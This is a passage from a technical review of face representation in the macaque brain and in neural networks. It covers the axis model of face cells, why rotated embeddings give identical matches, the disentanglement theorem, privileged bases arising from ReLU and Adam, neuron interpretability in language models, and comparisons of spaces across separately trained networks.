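For each of 22 cells, Chang and Tsao calculated the cell's axis while they were still recording from it, then generated a grid of 144 faces that varied along the axis in one direction and at right angles to it in the other. On average, responses varied 8.5 per cent as much at right angles to the axis as along it. Faces that differed only at right angles to the axis produced almost the same response even when they looked very different to people, as the axis model predicts.

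The test also explained some cells that had looked like detectors for individuals. One AM cell responded strongly to only three of 25 faces, and the three did not resemble one another. All three lay far along the cell's axis but differed in directions at right angles to it. The cell's response rose very steeply towards the end of its axis, so only a few faces were far enough along to excite it.

Chang and Tsao compared the two models on 32 cells, fitting them to 1,900 faces and testing them on another 100. The axis model explained 57 per cent of the variance in the responses and the exemplar model 42 per cent. Because the cells' responses vary randomly, the most any model could explain was about 72 per cent. Simulated exemplar cells did not match the flat responses of the real ones, even when the simulated cells were eight times as sensitive in some directions as in others.

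The axis model is well supported, but its novelty is disputed. In a commentary on the paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) reject the claim that it "cracked the code" for faces. They point out that researchers had long reported that face cells fire at different rates for different people, and had suggested that many cells together represent a face. In their view, a cell that fires for a single person was never a serious alternative. The experiment with faces at right angles is stronger evidence for the axis model than the contrast with such cells, because it also rules out broad tuning around a preferred face.

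Cells elsewhere in the brain may work differently. Cao et al. (2025) note that some neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus respond to many different images of a particular person. These areas are involved in memory and receive processed information from the visual areas, so axis cells in the face patches could provide input to these neurons.

### Rival models of the same cells

Even if a cell responds to position along an axis, how researchers describe that axis depends on the space in which they look for it. In *Explaining face representation in the primate brain using different computational models*, Chang, Egger and colleagues (2021) recorded from AM again, using photographs of real faces, and compared how well many models explained the cells' responses. The active appearance model, which has separate shape and appearance dimensions, did better than all the others except CORnet-Z,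 a neural network trained to classify objects other than faces. It matched CORnet-Z on some sets of photographs and did better on others.

This result gives some support to the idea that the cells' axes describe face shape and appearance, but less than the 2017 experiment seemed to. CORnet-Z had no landmarks or separate appearance dimensions, and it was not trained to tell people apart. On the photographs where it did equally well, the results are therefore not enough to establish that the axes describe shape and appearance.

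Networks trained to recognise people predicted the cells poorly. Chang and colleagues attribute this largely to lighting and similar factors, which affect neurons more than they affect these networks' units. This is consistent with the studies by Parde and colleagues, in which factors other than identity had little effect on single units. A face-recognition network may therefore be a poor model of the monkey's face patches, although both perform well with faces. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* (2020) measured how strongly the units of several networks preferred shape or appearance, and found that the networks resembled the anterior face areas but not the middle ones.

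The axes may not be specific to faces at all. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, showed monkeys hundreds of objects that were not faces. Each cell's pattern of responses to these objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. The features of deep networks explained this connection, but colour and simple measures of shape did not. The responses to objects also provided information about the cells that their responses to faces did not.

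A follow-up, *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024), used pictures of objects in which people see a face, such as a belt with holes that look like eyes. The researchers fitted a model to each recording site's responses using only pictures without real or illusory faces, and the model could predict the site's preference for illusory faces. The preference came mostly from separate parts, such as dark holes or a round egg yolk, and did not require the parts to be arranged like a face.

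### Axes that change within a tenth of a second

The newest experiments suggest that a face cell has more than one axis. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from face patches in three macaques viewing 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects. They described each picture by 60 dimensions taken from AlexNet, an object-recognition network, and calculated two axes for each cell, one from its responses to faces and one from its responses to objects. If a cell had a single axis for everything, the two would have agreed, but they were almost uncorrelated, and the face axis could not predict the cell's responses to objects at all.

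Shi and colleagues then calculated the axes for each successive 20-millisecond period. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the axes for faces and objects roughly agreed, and both pointed from objects towards faces. This would help a monkey detect that a face is present. Shortly afterwards, the axis for faces reversed along the two main dimensions in 62 per cent of the cells in ML, while the axis for objects stayed the same. The cells also began to respond to finer differences between faces.

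The timing rules out a simpler explanation for the two axes, that a cell has one fixed but curved response. Such a response could have different slopes among faces and among objects, as a hill does on its two sides, but it could not reverse its slope for the same faces a few hundredths of a second later. Shi and colleagues also found that a program fitted to the early responses failed completely when they used it to reconstruct faces from the later ones.

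The early and late axes may reconcile Vinken and colleagues' findings with the older view that these cells are specialised for faces. Shi and colleagues interpret the switch as a move from detecting a face to telling faces apart, and with enough cells, reconstructions from the later responses did identify faces better. The psychologist Johannes Fahrenfort, quoted in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), considers that interpretation unproven and suggests the switch might instead reflect a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience.

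Chang and Tsao had combined the early and late periods in their reconstructions by using responses from 50 to 300 milliseconds. Their axis model still predicted the combined responses well, but a single axis does not show the reversal. Tsao, who worked on both studies, now says in Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?* that the idea of static tuning is "simply not true". The units of an ordinary face-recognition network do not have this complication, because they produce only one activation per photograph.

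### From an axis to a property

If a response is axis-like, we can predict that two faces will produce the same response when they differ only at right angles to the axis. This tells us more than knowing that firing increases with a named feature. For example, an earlier experiment with cartoon faces found cells that fired faster as the distance between the eyes grew. That result alone could not show whether such a cell responds to eye distance or to a mixture of features that includes it. If changing another feature along with eye distance leaves the response the same, "eye distance" is at best an incomplete label.

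But a unit can pass this test without representing any property that matters. A randomly weighted sum of Chang and Tsao's 50 coordinates has an axis and is perfectly flat at right angles to it. When Chang and Tsao trained a small artificial network to recognise 500 people, without giving it any information about shape or appearance dimensions, the axis model explained 80 per cent of the variance in its final units, compared with 67.5 per cent for the exemplar model. A unit calculates a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer, so if those activations vary roughly linearly with shape and appearance, the unit will be axis-like whatever its weights are.

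Some axes might still correspond to properties that people can name, as *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021) argues for some face cells. Showing this requires evidence about the direction of the axis as well as the flatness around it. It also requires more varied images, including objects other than faces. Chang and Tsao's main experiment used only frontal faces, so it could not have revealed a response to head angle or shown how the same cells respond to an egg or a belt. If a cell fires faster as chins get rounder, "round chin" and "roundness" predict the same responses to faces with different chins but different responses to an egg.

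## Why can the same space be described with different axes?

A label such as "round chin" can fail because another property varies along the same axis. A more basic difficulty is that the same faces, at the same distances from one another, can be described with infinitely many sets of axes, and nearest-neighbour matching works equally well with all of them.

### Turning the example by 45 degrees

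In the matching example, three people from a gallery (A, B and C) and a probe (P) lay on a circle. Suppose we rotate all four points 45 degrees anticlockwise and keep the axes fixed. A point (x, y) then moves to ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

| Point | Before | After | Squared distance from P, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.4 |
| B | (0, 1) | (−0.707, 0.707) | 0.8 |
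| C | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.990, −0.141) | 2 |
| P | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.141, 0.990) | 0 |

The squared distance from P to A is now (0.141 − 0.707)² + (0.990 − 0.707)² = 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.4, as before. A is still the nearest and within the threshold of 0.5. But P's first coordinate has fallen from 0.8 to 0.141. If that coordinate measured nose width, A would have the widest nose before the turn and C afterwards, although the photographs are the same. Both versions of the system accept and reject the same people, so we cannot use their recognition behaviour to justify labelling the first coordinate "nose width".

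The space still contains whatever the first coordinate, x, originally encoded. If u and v are the new coordinates, then x = (u + v)/√2, so the property now lies along the diagonal. A linear probe would find it as easily as before, with different weights. The rotation therefore undermines claims about single coordinates but not claims about directions.

### Every rotation keeps the distances

In any number of dimensions, a rotation is a square table of numbers Q that turns a point x into Qx. It satisfies Q'Q = I, where Q' is Q with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the table that leaves every point where it is. Mirror reflections satisfy the same equation. For two embeddings x and y,

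|Qx − Qy|² = (x − y)'Q'Q(x − y) = (x − y)'(x − y) = |x − y|²

so the squared distance stays the same. The cosine does too, because (Qx)·(Qy) = x'Q'Qy = x·y. Averages rotate along with the points, so matching to prototypes also gives the same answers. In a plane, one angle is enough to specify a rotation. In 512 dimensions it takes 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 angles.

The rotated system is also a network that someone could have trained. Suppose the last layer computes the embedding e = Mh + b from the previous layer's activations h. Replacing M with QM and b with Qb gives the rotated embedding Qe without adding units or weights. The training loss is the same for both networks. FaceNet's triplet loss depends only on distances between embeddings, and ArcFace's loss depends only on the angles between embeddings and the direction representing each person in the training set, which can be rotated by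 Q too.

The gallery and the probe must still share one set of axes. If a company rotated its network by 45 degrees but kept its old gallery, P would land at (0.141, 0.990). The squared distance from there to B's stored point at (0, 1) is only 0.02, so the program would name the wrong person.

### Readouts and compression networks allow more than rotation

The linear readouts of 1990 leave even more freedom. Ignoring a constant, such a layer computes Wh from the hidden activations h. Let T be any invertible table, which may stretch and skew the space as well as turn it. If the hidden activations become Th and the output weights become WT⁻¹, the output is

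WT⁻¹Th = Wh

and every answer stays the same.

Suppose a "female" unit computes the score 2h1 + h2. If we replace the first activation with g1 = h1 + h2 and keep the second as g2 = h2, the same score is 2g1 − g2. The second unit responds to every photograph exactly as before, but its weight has changed from 1 to −1. Someone who inferred a unit's meaning from its output weight would take the second unit as evidence of a woman's face in the original description and of a man's face in the new one.

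Nearest-neighbour matching rules out most of these changes because they alter distances. For example, the points (0, 0) and (1, −1) have a squared distance of 2, but the change above moves the second point to (0, −1) and reduces the squared distance to 1. Which changes are allowed therefore depends on how the rest of the system uses the activations.

The same argument applies to a compression network if both its layers are linear. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) shows this briefly for two linear layers with weights W1 and W2. The network computes W2W1x, which equals W2O⁻¹OW1x for any rotation O, so a single hidden unit could stand for any feature while the outputs stay the same.

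This is why training such a network to copy images determines the principal subspace but not the axes within it. The images the output layer can produce are the mixtures of the columns of its weight matrix, W2, and replacing W2 with W2T⁻¹ doesn't change that set.

EMPATH was not quite linear, since each unit passed its summed input through an S-shaped function limited to values between −1 and 1. But Cottrell and Metcalfe gave the hidden layer a much lower learning rate than the output layer, because otherwise most of the hidden units got stuck fully on or fully off. An S-shaped function is nearly straight in the middle, so units that avoid the extremes behave almost linearly. This near-linearity is probably part of the reason the hidden units' receptive fields looked like noise.

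### Principal components are repeatable, which does not make them meaningful

PCA removes the effect of an arbitrary rotation. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations and v is a component with Cv = λv, rotating the activations by Q turns C into QCQ' and v into Qv. A face with activations x then has the coordinate (Qv)·(Qx) = v·x on that component, the same as before the rotation. Two researchers who start from differently rotated copies of a network will therefore find the same principal components, apart from an arbitrary choice of sign.

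When two components have the same variance, even this fails. If Cu = λu and Cv = λv, then for any numbers a and b

C(au + bv) = λ(au + bv)

so every direction in the plane of u and v is equally good as a principal component. Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties are common among the later components, and a fresh sample of photographs can swing those axes a long way round. If researchers first rescale the data so that all variances are equal, as they often do, PCA has no basis for choosing any axes at all.

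PCA also ranks directions by variance, which depends on more than how useful a property is. *Representation Biases: Variance Is Not Always a Good Proxy for Importance* reports that networks represent some features more strongly than others because of how complex the features are or how common they are in the data, and that these biases generally persist under different training algorithms. The first component of a face-space may therefore reflect a property that was easy to learn or common in the training data.

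### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

Researchers call a representation disentangled when each real factor behind a set of pictures, such as nose width or head angle, has its own coordinate. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no algorithm can find such a representation from unlabelled data without further assumptions about both the data and the model.

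The theorem concerns two or more statistically independent factors, z1 to zd, that generate the data. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f that leave the distribution of the factors unchanged but mix them completely, so that changing any one of the old factors changes all the new ones. The proof constructs such a function in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
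2. Convert each percentile into the matching value on a standard bell curve.
3. Apply a rotation or reflection whose table contains no zeros, so that each new value is a mixture of all the old ones.
4. Reverse the conversions of steps 2 and 1.

The third step works because a cloud of points whose coordinates follow these independent bell curves is perfectly round. Its density is proportional to e^(−(z1² + … + zd²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre. Rotating the cloud leaves it unchanged, so the mixed values also follow independent bell curves.

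Suppose nose width w and masculinity m are independent and both follow a standard bell curve. Let p = (w + m)/√2 and q = (w − m)/√2, which are also independent and follow standard bell curves. One image generator might draw faces from w and m. Another might start from p and q, calculate w = (p + q)/√2 and m = (p − q)/√2, and draw the same faces. Both produce the same photographs equally often, so an algorithm that receives only photographs must give the same coordinates in both cases. If its first coordinate is w, it has isolated one of the first generator's factors, but that coordinate is a mixture of the second generator's factors. People find nose width a more natural factor than "nose width plus masculinity", but that preference doesn't come from the photographs.

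The theorem does not rule out success in practice. It assumes that the factors are independent, but beards and masculinity clearly go together. Locatello and colleagues nevertheless expect a similar result for factors that are not independent. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem does not account for structure in real data, which may favour some solutions over others.

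Locatello and colleagues therefore also tried it. They trained 12,600 networks, using six methods at six strengths, with 50 random starts each, on seven collections of simple images such as drawn shapes and model cars. The random start and the settings mattered more than the method, and the team found no reliable way to pick out the well-separated networks without labels.

The theorem does not apply directly to face-recognition training, which uses labels. Identity labels distinguish a face's lasting properties from those that change between photographs, but they do not include measurements such as nose width. The rotation argument still holds for an embedding whose loss depends only on distances or angles.

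### The older problem in factor analysis

Psychologists met the same difficulty in factor analysis, a method they developed in the early twentieth century to explain scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities. The model is x = Lf + noise, where x holds a person's test scores, f holds the person's abilities, and L describes how much each test depends on each ability. If the abilities are uncorrelated and have equal variance, replacing f with Qf and L with LQ', where Q is a rotation matrix and Q' is its transpose, does not change the predicted correlations between tests.

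This is the rotation problem. If a set of test scores fits "verbal ability" and "mathematical ability", it fits "general ability" and "a leaning towards words over numbers" just as well, since those are the sum and the difference of the first pair. Psychologists argued for decades about which description was right, and they could not settle it from the correlations. L. L. Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation in which each test depends on as few factors as possible, an early use of sparsity to select axes.

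Data with a less symmetrical shape can make it possible to recover the original axes. If two independent factors are spread evenly instead of in bell curves, the points fill a square. Turning the square by 45 degrees stands it on a corner, and the new coordinates are no longer independent, because a point at the far right can only be halfway up. Independent component analysis uses such clues to find the original axes, and Locatello and colleagues call the 1994 proof that it works for linear mixtures a milestone for factor analysis. The method doesn't work in general, because a nonlinear function can bend the square into a round cloud, turn it, and bend it back, as the four steps above do.

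### A nonlinearity in each unit ties the network to its axes

So far every step after the rotation has been linear or has used only distances. Most hidden layers also apply a nonlinearity to each unit separately. The most common is the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose C's coordinates, (0.6, −0.8), are the summed inputs to two rectified units. The units output (0.6, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (0.990, −0.141), and the units output (0.990, 0). Rotating that back gives (0.7, −0.7), so the order of rotating and rectifying changes the result. The squared distance between the activations for A and C is 0.16 without the rotation and 0.58 with it, so the next layer receives a differently arranged set of points.

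Reordering the units, or multiplying a unit's activation by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, still leaves the network's calculation unchanged. Most rotations do change it, so the unit axes have a special role in the computation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with them, but warns that they often do not. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) explains this encouragement using the plane formed by two units. The rectifier leaves points with two positive coordinates unchanged, sends points with two negative coordinates to zero, and moves points with one of each onto an axis.

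Brown and colleagues tested whether later layers could compensate for a rotation. They took an image-recognition network with 92 per cent accuracy, applied a random rotation to the sums in its first layer, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then repeated this with the second layer, and so on. Retraining could not undo the damage, which was about as bad as giving the frozen layers random weights. So the unit axes mattered to this network, although separate training runs did not end up with the same ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) still reports some agreement between image networks, because their units match one another better than randomly rotated axes do.

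A nonlinearity has this effect only if some of the data trigger it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical account of why networks come to have privileged axes, calls a unit's axis "used" when the unit's nonlinearity affects what happens downstream. If a rectified unit's summed input is positive for every face photograph, the unit never sets a value to zero. It is then linear on faces, and a neighbouring linear layer could absorb it.

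A penalty on the sum of the absolute activations, which favours sparse representations, also breaks the symmetry, because that sum is 1 for A before the 45-degree turn and 1.41 after it. Labels break it if the designer trains a particular coordinate to equal a measured nose width, since any rotation would then increase the error.

### Why an embedding differs from a rectified hidden layer

Many face-recognition networks compute the embedding with a linear layer that has no rectifier after it. The hidden units before that layer have privileged axes, but the embedding need not, because one can rotate M, the last table of weights, without affecting any of the nonlinearities before it. Reading individual units may therefore be worthwhile in the hidden layer but not in the embedding, even though only one multiplication separates them.

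An embedding with negative coordinates did not come straight from a rectifier, because rectified activations are never negative. The dot product of two lists of rectified activations therefore cannot be negative, so no two faces can be more than 90 degrees apart.

Some networks include a step that treats the embedding's coordinates separately. ArcFace's standard design follows the linear layer with batch normalisation, which adjusts the average and spread of each coordinate during training. This could favour rotations in which the coordinates have similar variances. But many rotations meet that condition, and meeting it doesn't make a coordinate correspond to a facial feature such as the nose.

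Parde and colleagues found gender and viewpoint spread evenly over all 512 units of their network, as one would expect if the axes had no special role. We cannot tell from this whether the rectified units one layer earlier would show the same even spread.

### How the optimiser can favour some axes

Even when the loss is the same for every rotation, the training algorithm may not treat all rotations alike. Plain gradient descent does, because it moves the weights in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, so rotating the initial weights rotates every later step in the same way. Adam, the usual algorithm for training language models, instead keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average. On the first step, this makes all the weights move by the same amount, whatever the size of their gradients.

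Suppose the loss for two weights falls fastest in the direction (0.8, 0.6). Gradient descent moves that way, while Adam's first step goes along (1, 1). If we rotate the weights by 45 degrees before training, the best direction becomes (0.141, 0.990), but Adam still steps along (1, 1). Rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0), which changes only the first weight. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* proposes making the same comparison for a whole network by rotating the parameters, training, and then reversing the rotation. Gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

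Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, measured how much this matters. Part of a language model depends on two tables of weights only through their product, so rotating both tables together does not change its output. Singh trained pairs of networks that initially differed only by such a rotation. The two networks remained equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the relative difference between their products was 56 per cent.

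The clearest evidence that this can produce special coordinates comes from transformers, the design behind most language models. Every layer of a transformer reads from and writes to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, through linear maps, so the stream should have no special axes. But in earlier work, Tim Dettmers found a few coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than the others.

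In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why the stream has special axes. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. It was far above 3 in the stream's own axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They then trained models that rotated the stream each time they read from it or wrote to it. These models performed as well as the original without the special axes, so the original had not needed them. Elhage and colleagues ruled out a normalising step and judged rounding errors an unlikely cause. This left the Adam optimiser as the main suspected cause, though they did not consider the question settled.

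Language models' own axes seem to match linguistic properties only slightly better than random axes do. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied the residual streams of 12 language models. For each of several properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, they found the single coordinate that correlated best with it and measured the correlation on new examples. They repeated this after random rotations, and after a rotation chosen to make the correlations as high as possible. The models' own axes beat the random ones by an average of 0.018 to 0.054 in correlation, depending on the property, and fell far short of the best rotation.

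Like the residual stream, a linear face embedding has no nonlinearity of its own, so a similar slight preference for the unit axes would not be surprising. Any such preference may depend on the training algorithm. Deng and colleagues trained ArcFace using gradient descent with momentum, which works the same way however the axes are rotated, while Schroff and colleagues trained FaceNet with AdaGrad, which, like Adam, scales each weight's step separately.

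### Single neurons in language models

Each layer of a transformer also contains hidden units with a nonlinearity, called neurons. For years, most researchers thought these neurons were too muddled to interpret individually. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network uses the same units for unrelated features when it has more features than units.

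In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was largely wrong. The paper counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent muddle to neurons that branch out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

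The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested short written descriptions of neurons in another model. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text. The paper still found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a question about the Gospels. Although the questions are unrelated, the neuron adds the name "John" to the output in both cases.

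*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) independently supports treating neurons as useful units. It found them as sparse a set of features as those that researchers extract by training a separate network. But a sparse set can still contain many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions nearly intact. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That study did not test the 90 per cent figure, which Cammarata describes as a rough number that depends on what counts as one job.

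### What carries over to faces

These findings apply most naturally to the rectified hidden units of a face network and are weaker evidence about its embedding, whose coordinates usually come from a linear layer. Cammarata's results for image networks are closer to the case of faces. Cammarata could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, an older image classifier. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. de Varda and colleagues also cite work by Khosla and others, in which the unit axes of vision networks were much closer to the best possible axes than those of language models were.

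A network that sorts pictures into cars, dogs and so on uses categories that people already name, whereas a face network has to separate thousands of individuals who share the same basic features. The standard of success also differs. An audit can reasonably count a neuron as having one main function if it responds to a group of related things, but for faces, those related things are often the labels the audit has to choose between. A unit that responds to wide noses and masculine features together might be counted as having one function, "masculine faces with wide noses", which would leave open whether "nose width" is the right label. That description could also predict very accurately which of two photographs activates the unit, if the other photograph were chosen at random.

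Shone and Dunlap's method is harder to transfer to a face network. A language neuron's contribution shows up as words, so researchers can see that it adds "John". A hidden unit just before a face embedding adds a fixed direction to the embedding, given by its column in the table M, and researchers still have to find out how that direction affects the match.

Testing whether the embedding's axes are special at all is easier. One can measure how closely the best single unit lines up with the direction for an attribute such as glasses, then repeat the measurement after many random rotations of the axes. Among 512 randomly oriented perpendicular axes, the closest one typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with any given direction. If the network's best unit does no better, there is no more reason to label it "glasses" than to give that label to the closest random axis.

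## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same space?

When two networks are trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights, the seventh unit in one may respond to something quite different from the seventh unit in the other. The networks may not even have the same number of units. Any comparison of their spaces therefore has to ignore the axes. Comparing distances is the natural choice, because rotating or reflecting a space doesn't change them.

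### Comparing distances instead of coordinates

Fodor and Lepore had objected to Churchland that nobody can tell whether two spaces are the same without first establishing that their axes mean the same thing. In reply, Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a comparison that makes no use of the axes:

1. Feed the same m inputs to both networks and record the hidden activations for each input.
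2. In each network, calculate the distance between every pair of points. This gives two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances, in the same order.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if the distances in one list rise in a straight line with those in the other, 0 if there is no such relation, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

Suppose a network with two units places three photographs at A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 4), and a network with three units places them at (1, 1, 1), (7, 1, 1) and (1, 9, 1). The networks give each photograph different coordinates, but every distance between photographs in the second network is exactly twice the distance in the first, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. The table adds two more networks.

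| Network | A to B | A to C | B to C | Correlation with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Second | 6 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Third | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 5 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The shapes can differ even when the correlation is 1. A network with distances of 13, 14 and 15 would also have a correlation of 1 with the first network, although its triangle is nearly equilateral and the first network's has a right angle.

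Townsend also describes a measure that Churchland had suggested. It is calculated by dividing the difference between each pair of corresponding distances by their sum, averaging the results and subtracting the average from 1. In the example, the second network, which is a perfect enlargement, scores 0.67, while the fourth, which has the order of distances reversed, scores 0.83 and so counts as more similar. Townsend found that the two measures can disagree in practice too, and preferred the correlation.

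### Colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell tried their method on networks that classified 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. The inputs were measurements of the light each sample reflected at 12 wavelengths. They encoded these measurements in several ways, which they compared to species with different sense organs. One group of networks received the measurements as decimals, another as 96 binary digits, and a third as graded bumps of activation. A fourth group received only the sample's serial number, which still contained some information because the samples were ordered by colour.

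Each encoding had five networks, each with three hidden units and its own starting weights. All correlations between networks with the same encoding were above 0.87. Townsend, who repeated the experiments with similar results, reports that these correlations were above 0.9 in the longer version Laakso and Cottrell published in 2000. Correlations between networks with different encodings were above 0.8 if neither used serial numbers, and somewhat lower if one did.

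Some of this similarity was already in the inputs. Before training, the distances between samples in the decimal and graded encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, so the match between their hidden layers is unsurprising. The binary encoding is a better test, because its distances had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those of the other two. Training brought these networks' spaces closer together than their inputs had been.

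The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units could not learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation was 0.934. The correlation between hidden layer and input was only 0.23 for networks that received decimals, so the hidden layers were not just copies of the input.

But the correlation between networks that received decimals and networks that received serial numbers fell to about 0.3, although both kinds had learned the colours. Laakso and Cottrell think this was probably because they trained these networks for less time. The encoding may also have contributed, since a serial number roughly indicates a sample's category but gives very little information about its exact shade. Either way, two networks can learn the same five categories and still have quite different distances.

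### Face networks with many and few hidden units

Townsend studied this problem using faces. He used 80 photographs of ten people showing different emotions, from the California Facial Expressions (CAFE) collection, and 165 photographs of 15 people from a Yale collection, which also vary in lighting and in whether the person wears glasses. His networks had one output unit per person and, unlike the compression network of 1990, learned their hidden layers by learning to name the people in the photographs.

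For each collection, Townsend trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units and 105 smaller ones, five at each size from 5 to 25 units. They correctly named 91 to 99 per cent of the photographs withheld from training. He then calculated three correlations for each pair of networks: one over all the photographs, one over the prototypes, and one over the photographs of each person separately.

| Distances compared | CAFE, 80 units | Yale, 80 units | CAFE, 5–25 units | Yale, 5–25 units |
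|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between all photographs | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Between prototypes | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Between photographs of one person | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

(Townsend's text gives 0.06 in place of the 0.08.)

The small networks had similar spaces by Laakso and Cottrell's measure. Yet knowing that two people were neighbours in one network barely helped predict whether they were neighbours in another. The only similarity between the networks' spaces was that each person's photographs formed a cluster.

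Clusters alone can produce a score this high. The 80 CAFE photographs make 3,160 pairs, of which 280 show the same person. Suppose two networks both place photographs of the same person about 1 apart and photographs of different people about 2 apart, and the distances vary around these averages independently in each network, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The two spaces then share only the grouping of photographs by person. The difference between the two kinds of pair contributes a variance of (280/3,160) × (2,880/3,160) = 0.081, and the independent variation adds 0.13², or 0.017. The correlation between the two networks' distances is the shared variance divided by the total, 0.081/0.098 = 0.83, which matches the score of the small CAFE networks.

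It is less clear why the larger networks also arranged the people alike. Wide layers may preserve the distances between photographs better, even before training. Eighty random weighted sums of the pixels preserve these distances fairly well, so two untrained wide layers are already similar, whereas five sums preserve them poorly. If so, the shared arrangement may reflect lighting and hairlines more than anything the networks learned about people. One could test this by correlating the hidden distances with the distances between the raw photographs, as Laakso and Cottrell did for colours.

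The arrangement did not clearly match human judgement either. Townsend ranked the people in one 80-unit network by their distance from a chosen person and doubted that human observers would agree with the order.

Comparing prototypes is also more practical, because the two networks can receive different photographs of the same people, while comparing all points requires giving both the same photographs. This answers an objection by the philosopher Garzón, who pointed out that two people can share a concept without having encountered the same examples of it.

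### Mapping one recognition network onto another

For modern face-recognition networks, researchers have gone beyond comparing distances and calculated the map from one space to the other. If a_i and b_i are the embeddings that two networks give to photograph i, the best linear map is the table M that minimises

Σ |M a_i − b_i|²

over a set of photographs. M can rotate, stretch and skew the space. To allow rotation only, one uses the fact that any such table amounts to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and a second rotation (either of which may include a reflection). A standard method breaks down the table of covariances between the two sets of embeddings in this way and throws out the stretch.

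McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, made maps between the spaces of four networks that differed in design, training photographs or both. They fitted each map to 2,700 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person. They then measured how accurately the networks could tell whether two new photographs showed the same person, when one photograph went through the first network and the map, and the other through the second network. Accuracy was between 98.7 and 99.5 per cent when both photographs went through the same network, and using two networks with a map lowered it by at most 1 per cent. Without a map, accuracy across two networks was close to guessing, so their spaces had different axes.

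The 2021 follow-up, *Canonical Face Embeddings*, used the harder IJB-C photographs and ten networks, which give 90 maps. McNeely-White and colleagues fitted each map to 11,856 photographs and tested it on others from the same collection. With one false match in 100 allowed, the average share of true pairs recognised was:

| Comparison | True pairs recognised |
|---|---|
| Within one network | 96% |
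| Between networks, after a linear map | 95% |
| Between networks, after a rotation | 91% |

The rotation is the stricter test of whether two spaces have the same distances. Its extra loss suggests that the distances are similar but not identical, and that some stretching makes them match more closely.

Many of the rotations fitted to only 256 photographs worked almost as well as those fitted to all 11,856. With 256 photographs, the data can determine a rotation in at most 256 of the 512 dimensions, leaving it arbitrary in the rest. The result makes sense if the information needed for this test lies in far fewer than 512 dimensions.

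A threshold that allows one false match in 100 is very lenient, though, and the results worsened at stricter thresholds, especially for maps from simpler networks to more complex ones. One network did well on its own but poorly when mapped to three of the weaker ones. Its training used a random tenth of the people at each step, while a near-identical network trained with all of them transferred well. The spaces therefore share enough to tell most people apart, but not necessarily enough to find one person among millions.

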